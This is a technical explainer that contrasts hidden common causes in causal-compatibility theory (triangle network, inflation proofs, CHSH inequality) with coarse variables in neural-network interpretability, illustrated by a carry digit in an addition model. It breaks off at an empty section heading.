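# Two meanings of "latent variable": hidden common causes in causal-compatibility theory and high-level variables in neural networks

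## Two meanings of "hidden variable"

Causal-compatibility theory is a body of results in statistics and the foundations of physics. Researchers use it to test whether a proposed diagram of causes and effects, in which some causes are unmeasured, could have produced a given set of measurements. Causal abstraction is a framework for relating a detailed causal description of a system to a simpler one. Much of its use is in interpretability research, where people try to find out whether the thousands of numbers inside a neural network carry out a procedure that a person could write down, such as addition with a carry digit.

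Causal-compatibility theory and neural network research both use the terms "latent variable" and "hidden variable", but with different meanings. In compatibility theory, the term refers to a common cause of the observed data whose own value was not recorded. In neural network research, it usually refers to a summary of numbers that the researcher has in full. Many theorems from one field do not apply in the other, despite the shared terms.

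### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can directly influence the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to the variable where it started. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the stock example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise and fall together even though ice cream doesn't cause violence. Hot weather raises both, so the graph has an arrow from temperature to sales, an arrow from temperature to crime, and no arrow between sales and crime.

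Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from the values of the variables with arrows into it. In *Causality*, Pearl (2019) writes each mechanism as a function with an extra term for whatever the graph leaves out. If the graph shows a sprinkler and rain as the causes of a wet lawn, the extra term could stand for morning dew. A table of probabilities can replace the function and its extra term. Suppose half of all days are hot, sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold ones, and crime is high on 60% of hot days and 20% of cold ones. Multiplying along the graph gives the probability of any combination. A hot day with high sales and high crime has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a cold day with the same sales and crime has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

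Suppose now that the shops and the police kept records, but nobody recorded the temperature. We can describe the remaining variables by marginalising temperature, which means summing the probabilities over its values. High sales with high crime then has probability 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26. The same sums for the other combinations give high crime on 52% of high-sales days and 28% of low-sales days. The two recorded variables are correlated, but temperature, which produced all of the correlation, no longer appears in the table.

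An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell imagine somebody shutting all the ice cream shops. This removes every arrow into sales from the graph but leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so temperature still affects crime in the same way. Crime is then high on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of days, and the percentage would be the same if somebody forced sales up. In the usual notation, P(crime | sales) is the probability of high crime after observing sales, and P(crime | do(sales)) is the probability after setting them.

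Testing causal compatibility means reasoning in the other direction, from the records to the graph. In *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz (2018) divide a graph's variables into observed and latent ones, where "latent" simply means unobserved, and ask whether the graph could have generated a given distribution over the observed ones. For sales and crime alone the answer is always yes, because a hidden cause with enough different values can account for any distribution over two variables. Larger graphs do exclude some distributions. A compatibility test is a condition, often an inequality, that every distribution compatible with the graph must satisfy.

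### Behind the data, or made of it

Temperature in the shops-and-police records is a hidden common cause. *Hidden common cause* here means what *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) calls a latent confounder, "an unobserved cause of two or more observed variables". Morning dew affects only one observed variable, the lawn, so it counts as noise in that variable's mechanism. Police overtime may also go unrecorded, but it is an effect of crime, and marginalising it doesn't change how sales and crime relate.

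The records do not determine the value of a hidden common cause. On a day with high sales and high crime, the chance that it was hot is 0.24/0.26, or about 92%. One such day in thirteen was cold, and the two recorded values are not enough to tell which.

For the other meaning, suppose the sales come from five kiosks, each with its own ledger, and call a day "busy" if at least three of the five sold more than a hundred cones. No ledger has a column for "busy", so in that sense it is hidden, and a person could reasonably call it latent in the figures. But anyone who has all five ledgers can work it out with certainty. It is a *coarse variable*, which means that the values of finer variables, here the kiosks' sales, determine its value. The function from the five sales figures to yes or no is the coarse-graining map. It discards detail, because 16 of the 32 possible combinations of kiosks selling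 more than a hundred cones or not make a busy day.

Busyness also does not cause the kiosks' sales. It is those sales, described roughly.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, put both kinds of variable into one model and keep them apart. Their running example is a simulated experiment in which images go in and the activity of 100 neurons comes out. An image with a horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and an image with a vertical bar makes the same neurons fall into a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. Write I for the image, pixel by pixel, and J for the detailed neural recording. Their general model also allows for a confounder H that influences both (hunger would be one, if it changed both where an animal looks and how its neurons fire). The distribution of the recorded data is then

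P(J, I) = Σ_H P(J | I, H) P(I | H) P(H).

H appears in this formula only as a variable to sum over, like temperature above. "There is a horizontal bar" and "there is a pulse" do not appear in it. Each is a function of I or of J, and Chalupka and colleagues call such coarse variables "macro-variables". They describe the relation between a macro-variable and its underlying micro-variables as "constitutive". The exact firing time of every neuron determines whether a pulse is present, but the presence of a pulse does not determine the firing times, because a great many firing patterns count as a 30 Hz rhythm.

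### How the words collide

Much of the interpretability literature uses the vocabulary of compatibility theory for coarse variables. The recorded quantities in a neural network are its activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies how researchers locate a proposed variable, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, when no single unit carries it. Researchers use an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates on the activations, which the paper says "exposes a set of latent variables" that the representations encode. Each of these variables is a function of activations the researcher already has.

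For example, suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the alignment map takes them to half their sum and half their difference, (2, 1). The 2 is "latent" in the sense that neither unit has that value, but it is calculated directly from the activations rather than inferred, and it did not cause them.

Work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned components, has introduced another usage. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use "latent" as a noun for one such component, whose strength on a given input the autoencoder computes from the activations. They reserve "feature" for the property of the model that the component may or may not capture. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) applies "hidden variables" to a layer's activations, in keeping with the long-standing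 term "hidden layers" for the layers between input and output. In compatibility theory, however, these activations would count as observed variables, because their values can be measured directly.

A paper's field doesn't determine which meaning it uses either. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) is about language models, but it uses the upstream meaning, defining a concept (tense, sentiment, topic) as a discrete latent variable that helps generate the text the model reads. It argues that the model's internal representations are approximately linear mixtures of the concepts' log-posteriors, the logarithms of their probabilities given the text so far. These posteriors are functions of the text, while the concepts themselves are upstream of it. In the ice cream example, the temperature, which the records don't determine, corresponds to the concept, and the 92% figure, which anyone can calculate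 from the records, corresponds to its posterior probability.

### What the researcher already knows

How much of the detailed model researchers can inspect depends on why they want an abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, distinguish three settings. In the first, scientists have data at one level and causal hypotheses at another, as with weather or human brains. The detailed model then approximates a ground truth that they cannot access and usually do not care about. In the second, interpretability, the detailed model is the neural network itself, which Lorenz and Tull describe as "perfectly known". The third is causal representation learning, which tries to build AI systems that find suitable causal variables in raw data such as pixels, without full information about how many there are.

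A climate scientist who summarizes satellite readings in a coarse variable still has to worry about unrecorded influences on those readings. A researcher who runs a neural network on a chosen input and saves every activation has no such worry about the inside of the network, because the weights and the input account for each activation. There may well be hidden common causes in the world that produced the text or images. Within the network, the researcher lacks a coarse-graining map, because they don't know which function of the activations, if any, gives a variable that the computation depends on. This problem differs from a missing measurement, such as an unrecorded temperature, and collecting more samples of the same activations will not by itself solve it.

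### Three questions for any case

The recorded values determine busyness but not the temperature. This test can misclassify a variable, though, because the result depends on what was recorded. If the fifth kiosk's ledger is lost, then on any day when exactly two of the other four kiosks sold more than a hundred cones, the remaining figures don't determine whether the day was busy. Busyness still doesn't cause anything in the ledgers. The test can also fail in the other direction. If one kiosk opens on every hot day and no other days, and its opening days are recorded, the records determine whether a day was hot, even though the weather still causes the kiosk to open.

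So we also have to ask whether the variable is upstream of the recorded ones. Heat is upstream of them in every version of the story, but busyness never is. A coarse variable like busyness can still be upstream of other variables. For example, a busy day may lead the wholesaler to send a second van. Similarly, a carry digit, if a network has one, is made of activations in some layer and can still influence the answer the network prints.

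One could in principle change the temperature while holding the recorded variables fixed, by heating the town and forcing sales and crime to stay where they were, though this would be hard to do. Busyness cannot be changed this way, because the five figures determine how busy the day was. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the problem with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Repainting a red object blue also changes its shade, say from crimson to cyan, so there is no way to alter the colour and leave the shade alone. They conclude that colour and shade do not belong in the same causal graph, and they put them in two graphs, with a map from shades to colours between them.

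*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that interventions cannot reveal a causal relation between neural spikes and a coarse-graining of them, because the coarse-graining never changes unless the spikes do. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the coarse variable can affect some third thing, such as the bird's pecking. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that it can, and that the standard arguments against this view rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

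Researchers set a coarse variable by changing the fine ones. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on a macro-variable as a manipulation of the micro-variables to some state that has the desired macro-value. With the alignment map of the toy layer, changing the first new coordinate from 2 to 5 and mapping back turns the activations (3, 1) into (6, 4), so both activations change. Usually many states have the desired macro-value, and the effect can depend on which one is chosen. If a vertical bar is added to an image, the probability of a pulse is 0 if the image has no horizontal bar and 0.8 if it has one. "Vertical bar" is therefore not a well-defined cause of the pulse, but it is a well-defined cause of the rhythm, because every image with a vertical bar gives the same probability of the rhythm. Mossé and colleagues call the general requirement causal consistency. Intervening on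 the fine variables and then applying the coarse-graining map must give the same result as applying the map first and then intervening in the simpler model. When this holds, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

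## Three recorded variables with pairwise hidden causes

A single hidden cause can account for any distribution over the recorded variables it influences, because each of its values can correspond to one combination of their values. This is as true for thirty variables as for two, such as sales and crime. A graph can therefore exclude distributions only if no single hidden cause influences all the recorded variables. The triangle graph meets this condition because it has three recorded variables and three hidden causes, each influencing a different pair. It excludes some distributions that look ordinary.

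### When a distribution is compatible with a graph

Wolfe and colleagues define a causal model as a graph together with a probability table for each variable, given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. As with the ice cream figures, multiplying the tables and summing over the hidden variables gives the distribution over the recorded ones:

P(recorded variables) = Σ_hidden Π_X P(X | parents of X).

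The product has one factor for each variable X, hidden or recorded. A distribution over the recorded variables is compatible with the graph if some choice of tables produces it in this way. Finding one such set of tables is enough to show compatibility. Showing incompatibility is harder because the argument has to rule out every possible set of tables, no matter how many values the hidden variables have.

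When every variable is recorded, we can decide whether a distribution is compatible with a graph without a search. Any distribution over three variables satisfies P(a, b, c) = P(a) P(b | a) P(c | a, b), and the chain A → B → C requires the last factor to be P(c | b). The distribution is therefore compatible with the chain exactly when C is independent of A given B, and in that case we can calculate all three tables from the records. We can test any other fully recorded graph the same way, by checking each independence relation it implies against the data.

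When a graph has hidden variables, a failed check still rules it out, because any independence that the graph implies among the recorded variables must still hold. But some of the tables now refer to unrecorded values, and a distribution can pass every check even though no set of tables produces it. Wolfe and colleagues credit the physicist John Bell with noticing this first, in his work on quantum theory. If the recorded variables have finitely many values, a finite list of polynomial inequalities determines in principle whether the graph can produce a distribution. A general algorithm can derive the list, but it is far too slow for all but the simplest graphs.

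### The triangle

Picture three people, Ann, Bob and Cara, who play many rounds of a game in separate rooms. Before each round, every pair receives a random number that the third person doesn't see. Ann and Bob share the number γ, Ann and Cara share β, and Bob and Cara share α. The three numbers are independent of one another. Each person then announces 0 or 1, using the two numbers they know and perhaps a private coin. We write down the announcements A, B and C but never the numbers. The compatible distributions are those of the form

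P(a, b, c) = Σ_{α,β,γ} P(α) P(β) P(γ) P(a | β, γ) P(b | α, γ) P(c | α, β).

*Bell nonlocality in networks* (2021), a review of such problems in physics, describes the triangle as the simplest nontrivial network with no conditional independence between any pair. Each pair of recorded variables shares a hidden cause, so the two may be correlated, with or without conditioning on the third. Independence tests therefore can't rule out the triangle, because it implies no independence among the recorded variables.

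Some patterns are easy to produce. All three people can announce 0 in every round, or 1 in every round. If γ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, Ann and Bob can both announce it and always match. Cara doesn't know γ, so she matches them only half the time.

In perfect three-way correlation, all three people announce 0 in half of the rounds and all three announce 1 in the other half. "Always 000" and "always 111" are both compatible with the triangle, but an even mixture of the two seems to need a coin that all three people can see. To prove that it does, we have to show that they can't produce the mixture using only the pairwise numbers.

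### Inflation, step by step

Steudel and Ay were the first to prove the impossibility. Wolfe and colleagues prove it again with a method they call inflation, which turns a question about one graph into an easier question about a larger or rearranged graph built from copies of the original's parts.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some strategy produces perfect three-way correlation. Imagine a second Ann in a fourth room who follows the same rule. She knows the same β as Ann and Cara, but instead of the γ that Ann shares with Bob, she gets a new number γ′, drawn independently from the same distribution. Her announcement is A′.

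We can work out how A′ relates to C without knowing the strategy. The second Ann shares β with Cara, and each has one number the other lacks, just as with the first Ann and Cara. The sum for P(a′, c) is therefore the sum for P(a, c) with γ′ in place of γ. Since A always equals C, A′ always equals C too. Bob and Cara are unchanged, so B still always equals C. Therefore A′ always equals B.

But the second Ann and Bob share no number, so their announcements are independent. Because each is also a fair coin flip, they must differ in half of the rounds. This contradicts the previous conclusion, so no strategy exists.

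The argument never treats A′, B and C together as a copy of the original trio, because Ann and Bob share γ and the second Ann and Bob do not. In general, an inflation may contain several copies of each variable, and every copy must have copies of the original variable's parents and the same mechanism. A group of copies has the same distribution as the original variables whenever the hidden causes behind the group are arranged as they were in the original graph. Groups with no hidden causes in common are independent. The last step is to check whether any single distribution over all the copies satisfies these conditions.

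The same inflation also gives an inequality, which makes the result useful for patterns that fall short of perfect correlation. Code the announcements as −1 and +1, and write E for an average. For any three such numbers, a′c + bc − a′b is at most 1, as one can check by trying the cases, so

E[A′C] + E[BC] ≤ 1 + E[A′B].

As *Fully quantum inflation* (2025) observes of constraints like this one, it follows from probability theory alone and has nothing to do with the causal structure. The graph comes in afterwards. It lets us replace E[A′C] by E[AC], and it lets us replace E[A′B] by the product E[A]E[B], because A′ and B are independent. The result mentions only recorded variables:

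E[AC] + E[BC] ≤ 1 + E[A]E[B].

This tests whether a distribution is compatible with the triangle. Perfect three-way correlation fails because it gives 2 on the left side and 1 on the right. A distribution that always produces 000 gives 2 on both sides, so it passes.

Wolfe and colleagues studied how often Ann, Bob and Cara can all agree if 000 and 111 are equally common and the other six combinations share the remaining rounds equally. The inequality rules out agreement in more than 62.5% of rounds. A larger inflation, with two copies of each hidden cause and four of each recorded variable, lowers the limit to about 59.8%. Wolfe and colleagues also constructed models that achieve every level of agreement up to 50%.

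The exact boundary is difficult to find even when each variable has only two values. *Local models and Bell inequalities for the minimal triangle network* (2025) reports an exhaustive numerical search over the distributions that are unchanged when the three variables are permuted. It infers formulas for the boundary from the search and conjectures that they are the complete set of tight inequalities for these distributions.

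### Exactly one of three

For a second example, suppose exactly one person announces 1 in each round, and each person does so a third of the time. This pattern satisfies the inequality above and the versions we get by swapping the people or the labels 0 and 1. It is still impossible, but proving this requires a second copy of each person.

The second Ann shares β with Cara, the second Bob shares γ with Ann, and the second Cara shares α with Bob. Each of them gets a fresh draw for the other number, so no two of them share a number. In the original game Ann and Cara never both announce 1, so whenever the second Ann announces 1, Cara must announce 0. Likewise, when the second Bob announces 1, Ann must announce 0, and when the second Cara announces 1, Bob must announce 0. The three newcomers are independent, and each announces 1 a third of the time, so all three announce 1 in one round out of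 27. In those rounds Ann, Bob and Cara all announce 0, which never happens in the original game.

Several earlier methods miss this incompatibility. Independence checks cannot detect it, for the reason already given. Another family of tests uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a variable is. One such test for the triangle requires that the information A carries about C, plus the information B carries about C, not exceed the entropy of C. Perfect three-way correlation fails this test, with 1 + 1 bits against a limit of 1, but the exactly-one pattern passes, with about 0.25 + 0.25 bits against a limit of 0.92. No other entropy test could rule out the exactly-one pattern either, because some compatible distribution has exactly the same entropies, according to a result Wolfe and colleagues cite. They add that Kela and colleagues' covariance-based method also fails to detect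 the incompatibility.

The inflation behind this proof yields 4,884 inequalities for three two-valued variables. Wolfe and colleagues discarded the redundant ones and those that only require probabilities to be nonnegative, which left 52.

The first proof carries over to a triangle with quantum sources, because it redirects shares of the hidden causes without copying them. The second proof sends γ to Ann, Bob and the second Bob, which requires copying Bob's share of γ. *The Elegant Joint Measurement is Non-Classical in the Triangle Network* (2025) calls this a fanout inflation and notes that the copying assumes a classical source. Quantum systems cannot in general be copied, so the second proof does not carry over to quantum sources.

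### The Bell graph

The triangle graph implies no independence relations among the three recorded variables. The graph that Bell studied implies several, but a distribution can satisfy all of them and still be impossible for that graph to produce.

Cara now leaves the game. Ann and Bob share one hidden cause Λ, and in each round each of them receives a random recorded question, 0 or 1. Ann's question is X and Bob's is Y, so the graph is X → A ← Λ → B ← Y. It implies that X and Y are independent, that Ann's announcement A is independent of Y given X, and that Bob's announcement B is independent of X given Y.

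In the distribution named after Popescu and Rohrlich, which Tsirelson had found earlier, each announcement on its own is equally likely to take either value, whatever the questions are. The two announcements are equal unless both questions are 1, in which case they are opposite. Neither Ann nor Bob can learn anything about the other's question from their own announcement, so the distribution passes every independence check.

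To see that it is impossible, code the announcements as −1 and +1 again. Let E(x, y) be the average of their product when the questions are x and y, and define the score

S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1).

The Popescu–Rohrlich distribution scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Now fix the value of Λ and the outcome of any private coins. Ann then has a definite answer a₀ to question 0 and a₁ to question 1, and Bob has b₀ and b₁. Their contribution to the score is

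a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

One of the two brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the contribution is always 2 or −2, and the average cannot exceed 2. This limit is the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. It was the first compatibility test to use the strength of correlations as well as their presence or absence. The averaging step requires the questions to be independent of Λ. If Λ influenced the questions, Ann and Bob could prepare different answers for different questions and reach 4.

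We can also derive the limit by inflation, using two copies each of Ann, Bob and their questions. Wolfe and colleagues show that this one inflation is enough to detect every distribution that the Bell graph excludes. Nobody has found a single inflation that does the same for the triangle.

### Does inflation catch everything?

Navascués and Wolfe (2017), in *The Inflation Technique Completely Solves the Causal Compatibility Problem*, proved that every distribution incompatible with the triangle fails the test for at least one inflation.

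They arrange inflations in a sequence. The inflation of order n has n independent copies of each hidden cause. It has n² Anns, one for each pairing of a copy of β with a copy of γ, and likewise n² Bobs and n² Caras. If the original distribution is compatible with the triangle, then some distribution Q over all 3n² announcements meets two requirements. Relabelling the copies of a hidden cause must leave Q unchanged, and any n trios that are each arranged like the original and share no numbers with one another must behave like n independent rounds of the original game. Whether such a Q exists is a linear programming problem, which software solves routinely. If no such Q exists, the software also returns an inequality that the original distribution violates.

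By the theorem, any distribution that passes at order n lies within a distance proportional to 1/√n of a compatible one. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so every incompatible distribution fails at some order.

The proof uses three n-by-n tables, one filled with Ann's announcements, one with Bob's and one with Cara's. Three independent random numbers i, j and k between 1 and n determine which entries they read. Ann reads the entry in row i and column j of her table, Bob uses j and k, and Cara uses k and i. This is a legitimate strategy for the triangle game because exactly two people know each number. The first requirement on Q forces Q to be a mixture of randomly shuffled tables of this kind. In a mixture, the choice of tables could still give all three players shared randomness, which the game forbids. The second requirement rules this out, because such a choice would correlate separate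 rounds. A small error remains because independent draws sometimes reuse a row or column, while the trios in Q never do. This error shrinks as the tables grow.

In practice, a distribution can pass the test at a low order and still be impossible to produce with pairwise hidden causes. In the family of distributions described earlier, the second-order test rules out agreement among Ann, Bob and Cara only above about 59.8% of rounds. Navascués and Wolfe cite a separate theorem that, converted to the same scale, rules out everything above about 56.1%. They leave open whether some finite order is always enough for an exact answer. The computation also grows quickly with the order. With two-valued variables, order 2 involves 12 announcements and 4,096 unknown probabilities, while order 4 involves 48 announcements and about 280 trillion unknown probabilities. Navascués and Wolfe describe a brute-force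 computation at order 4 as already unrealistic.

Their proof also covers other graphs, after a preparatory step that removes arrows between recorded variables and rewrites hidden variables that have parents. Hidden variables with parents matter when only part of a network is recorded.

### Complete lists, and cutting a hidden cause's arrow

*Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that lists every constraint on the recorded variables for a large class of graphs. The method applies if the recorded variables have finitely many values and if, after all arrows that start at recorded variables are deleted, each group of variables that remains connected contains at most one hidden cause.

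The Bell graph qualifies. Ann can respond to her question in only four ways: always announce 0, always announce 1, repeat the question or announce its opposite. Bob has the same four, which makes 16 pairs. Whatever Λ is, its only effect is to select one of these pairs. Any distribution over the pairs is allowed, and each recorded probability is the sum of the probabilities of some of them. The compatible distributions therefore form a solid with flat faces and 16 corners. Standard software can compute the faces from the corners, and each face corresponds to an inequality. Of the 24 inequalities, 16 only require probabilities not to be negative, and the other eight are versions of the CHSH inequality.

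In a worked example, Sachs and colleagues add a third person with a question of their own and let one hidden cause influence all three announcements. The method returns 53,894 constraints, of which 53,856 are inequalities and 38 are equalities. The equalities follow from the independence relations and the rule that probabilities sum to 1, and 64 of the inequalities only forbid negative probabilities. An independence check would miss the remaining 53,792 inequalities. The conversion took about 19 minutes on a laptop. Physicists already knew the number of inequalities for this graph. The advance is a general method, with a proof that it finds every constraint. The method also yields the instrumental inequality, which this report later uses to test whether a claimed variable carries an input's whole effect.

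The method does not apply to the triangle because the triangle's three hidden causes belong to one connected group. On the Bell graph, any mixture of two compatible distributions is compatible, since Λ can determine which of the two is used. On the triangle, a mixture may be incompatible, as "always 000" and "always 111" showed, so the compatible distributions do not form a solid with flat faces. Sachs and colleagues suggest merging hidden causes when a graph has too many, which gives valid but possibly incomplete constraints. On the triangle, merging produces a single hidden cause that affects all three variables, which removes all the constraints.

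In *Latent splitting as a causal probe*, Zamora, Lauand and colleagues (2026) ask whether experiments can reveal more than the recorded data. Ordinary interventions on the triangle cannot. Forcing Ann to announce 1 does not affect Bob or Cara, because no arrow leaves A, so P(b, c | do(a)) = P(b, c).

One proposal is to cut a single arrow from a hidden cause to a recorded variable and give that variable a fresh, independent share with the same statistics. Cutting the arrow from γ to Ann puts the second Ann in the first Ann's place, so the inflation used to rule out perfect three-way correlation becomes an experiment that can be carried out. In a quantum laboratory, an experimenter can do this by blocking the photon that arrives from one source and sending in another. A classical model must then reproduce both the ordinary records and those from the altered runs, using the same mechanisms.

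This can expose patterns that ordinary records do not. Zamora and colleagues describe a quantum strategy with two-valued announcements. A classical triangle can reproduce the strategy's ordinary records, but no classical triangle can reproduce them together with the records from the altered runs. They derive a nonlinear inequality that detects this conflict, and they stress that the procedure requires access to the sources. Classical causal models usually treat hidden causes as out of the experimenter's reach, but researchers can replace any activation in a neural network.

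### Premises

The impossibility proofs for the triangle rest on three premises besides the arrows in the graph.

1. The hidden causes are independent of one another. If one further variable influenced α, β and γ, all three people could follow it, and perfect three-way correlation would be easy. A failed test therefore shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in a missing arrow or in the assumption of independence.

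2. The hidden causes may have any number of values. The proofs never mention how many values α has, so nobody can rescue an incompatible distribution by making the hidden causes richer. If we happened to know that each was a single bit, further distributions might become impossible, and these tests would not necessarily detect them.

3. We know the distribution over the recorded variables. Real records give frequencies from a limited number of rounds, and these can mislead. If Ann and Bob announce γ while Cara tosses a fair coin, all three will still agree ten times running in about one attempt out of a thousand. Anyone applying the inequalities to data has to allow for this sampling error, and has to assume that every round comes from the same distribution.

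## The carry digit in an addition model

A language model given the text "The sum of 27 and 64 is" should continue with 91. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gets more than 99% of such two-digit sums right. Nobody programmed a method of addition into it, so we have to find out how it adds. A schoolchild adds the ones digits first (7 + 4 = 11), writes down a 1, carries a 1, and then adds 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. If the model does something similar, some of its activations should represent the carry. They should show one pattern when the ones digits sum to ten or more and another when they don't, and the tens digit of the answer should depend on the pattern.

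Sutter and colleagues tested this hypothesis, which they took from a public benchmark of interpretability methods. The carry would be a coarse variable, so the task is to find its coarse-graining map and show that the model adds this way.

### A network that carries

The definitions are easier to follow with a network small enough to check by hand. (This one is only an illustration, and nobody supposes that Llama works like it.) Let s be the sum of the two ones digits and t the sum of the two tens digits. The network has four activations:

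h₁ = max(0, s − 9), h₂ = max(0, s − 10), h₃ = t, h₄ = s.

It then prints h₃ + h₁ − h₂ as the number of tens, followed by the last digit of h₄. For 27 + 64 the activations are (2, 1, 8, 11), so it prints 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 and then 1. For 18 + 11 they are (0, 0, 2, 9), so it prints 29.

The carry is h₁ − h₂, which is 1 when the ones digits sum to ten or more and 0 otherwise. No single activation equals the carry, since h₁ ranges from 0 to 9 and h₂ from 0 to 8.

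The schoolchild's method is a simpler causal model with a carry C, a tens sum T and a final digit O, each of which depends on the prompt. It prints T + C tens followed by O. The claim that the network carries out this method is a claim of constructive abstraction. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) introduced the definition, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to neural networks. To make such a claim, we divide the fine variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each coarse variable, and may leave some out. Each group gets a coarse-graining map, which must be able to produce every value of its coarse variable. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ form the group for C, with the map h₁ − h₂. The group for T is h₃ alone, and the group for O is h₄ alone, with the map "take the last digit".

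The matching condition is causal consistency, which we can now write as a formula:

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the simpler model after ω(i).

Here i is an intervention on the fine variables, τ applies all the coarse-graining maps at once, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the coarse variables. The condition must hold for every i that has a counterpart, and every intervention on the simpler model must be the counterpart of some i.

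Some interventions on fine variables have no counterpart in the simpler model. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three blocs of 33, where the simpler model records only each bloc's total. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc sets its total, but setting one vote has no counterpart because it restricts the total without fixing it. Setting only half of the carry's group has no counterpart either. If we set h₁ to 0 during 27 + 64 and leave h₂ at 1, the network prints 71, which the schoolchild's method can't produce with either value of the carry.

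Beckers and Halpern require ω to follow from τ. If we could choose them separately, very different models could look equivalent. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model and the two variables are unrelated in another. We could pair "set X₁ to 1" in the first model with "set both to 1" in the second. The resulting states would agree, and each model would count as a version of the other, although X₁ controls X₂ in only one of them.

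The map h₁ − h₂ also needs a restriction, because only the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and so on up to (9, 8) occur. Forcing the pair to (3, 0) would make the network add three tens, which no carry does. Beckers and Halpern require a coarse-graining map to give a value to every setting of its group. Geiger and colleagues let the map stay undefined for settings that no input produces, and the toy network satisfies their definition.

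### One swap

We can test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention. The base, which is the input the network runs on, is 27 + 64. The source, which supplies the replacement values, is 18 + 11. In the schoolchild's method, the base gives T = 8 and O = 1, and the source gives C = 0, so the predicted output is 81. In the toy network, we replace the base's (h₁, h₂) = (2, 1) with the source's (0, 0) and leave the other two activations unchanged. The network outputs 8 tens and 1 one, as predicted. If we exchange the base and source, the intervention changes the output from 29 to 39.

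The prediction is informative because 81 is not the correct answer to either prompt. Replacing all four activations would be less informative, because any network would then give 29, whatever its method.

One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of base and source inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the simpler model's answer after the corresponding swap. It turns the all-or-nothing matching condition into a score.

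We have to compare the score with a baseline of about 50%, which an accurate network would score even if the researcher swapped nothing. If all ones digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry, so two randomly chosen sums have the same carry in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of cases. In those cases, the hypothesis predicts that the swap will not change the output.

### Why the carry is not a hidden common cause

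Across many sums, h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together. A reader who has just seen the triangle game may think that something unrecorded influences both, and the carry seems an obvious candidate.

But the carry is more like the busy day than the temperature, because the values of h₁ and h₂ determine it. Anyone who knows that the pair is (2, 1) knows that the carry is 1, and nobody can change the carry without changing the pair.

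The carry doesn't explain the correlation between h₁ and h₂ either, because they remain perfectly correlated among sums with a carry, where h₂ is always h₁ − 1. By contrast, sales and crime are independent among hot days, so temperature explains their correlation. The common cause of h₁ and h₂ is s, the sum of the ones digits, which are visible in the prompt.

The carry affects the toy network's output. For 57 + 48, the network prints 105, but when we set the carry to 0 it prints 95, so both the hundreds digit and the tens digit change. In the simpler model, the carry is a common cause of those two digits, but it still isn't hidden as long as we have h₁ and h₂.

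### Searching for a carry

In Llama, nobody knows in advance which activations to group, and there may be no suitable group of individual units because the carry could be spread over thousands of activations that also have other functions. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert the activations into new coordinates and look for the carry there.

The standard method is *distributed alignment search*. A researcher picks a layer, a position in the text (for addition, the last token of the prompt) and a number of new coordinates to reserve for the carry. The program starts with an arbitrary rotation as its alignment map. For each pair of prompts, it converts both sets of activations to the new coordinates, replaces the base's reserved coordinates with the source's, converts back, and lets the rest of the network run. It then measures how improbable the network finds the answer that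 the hypothesis predicts:

loss = −log P(predicted answer | base prompt, swap).

The program adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to minimize this loss over the training pairs. The researcher then computes the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that were not used in the search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that the search is trained only on the answers after swaps, largely without accounting for how the coarse-graining map works. Researchers normally count finding a rotation with a low loss as enough evidence for the hypothesis.

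Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, trained a small recurrent network to add four-bit binary numbers and located activations that control its carries. Their method records how the answers change when one swaps each variable in the addition algorithm and when one swaps each of many candidate parts of the network. It then matches the two sets of changes by optimal transport, a mathematical technique for pairing collections with the smallest total mismatch. Using the result to narrow down a distributed alignment search made the search about 3.6 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

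Chang and colleagues say that a high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested, but "does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction". Their method produces what they call a handle, a recipe for which activations to change and by how much. A handle lacks the map from activation values to carry values that the definition requires. It may also scale the swap by a factor chosen to give the best score, so the altered activations might not be ones that either prompt would produce.

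### More than one perfect answer

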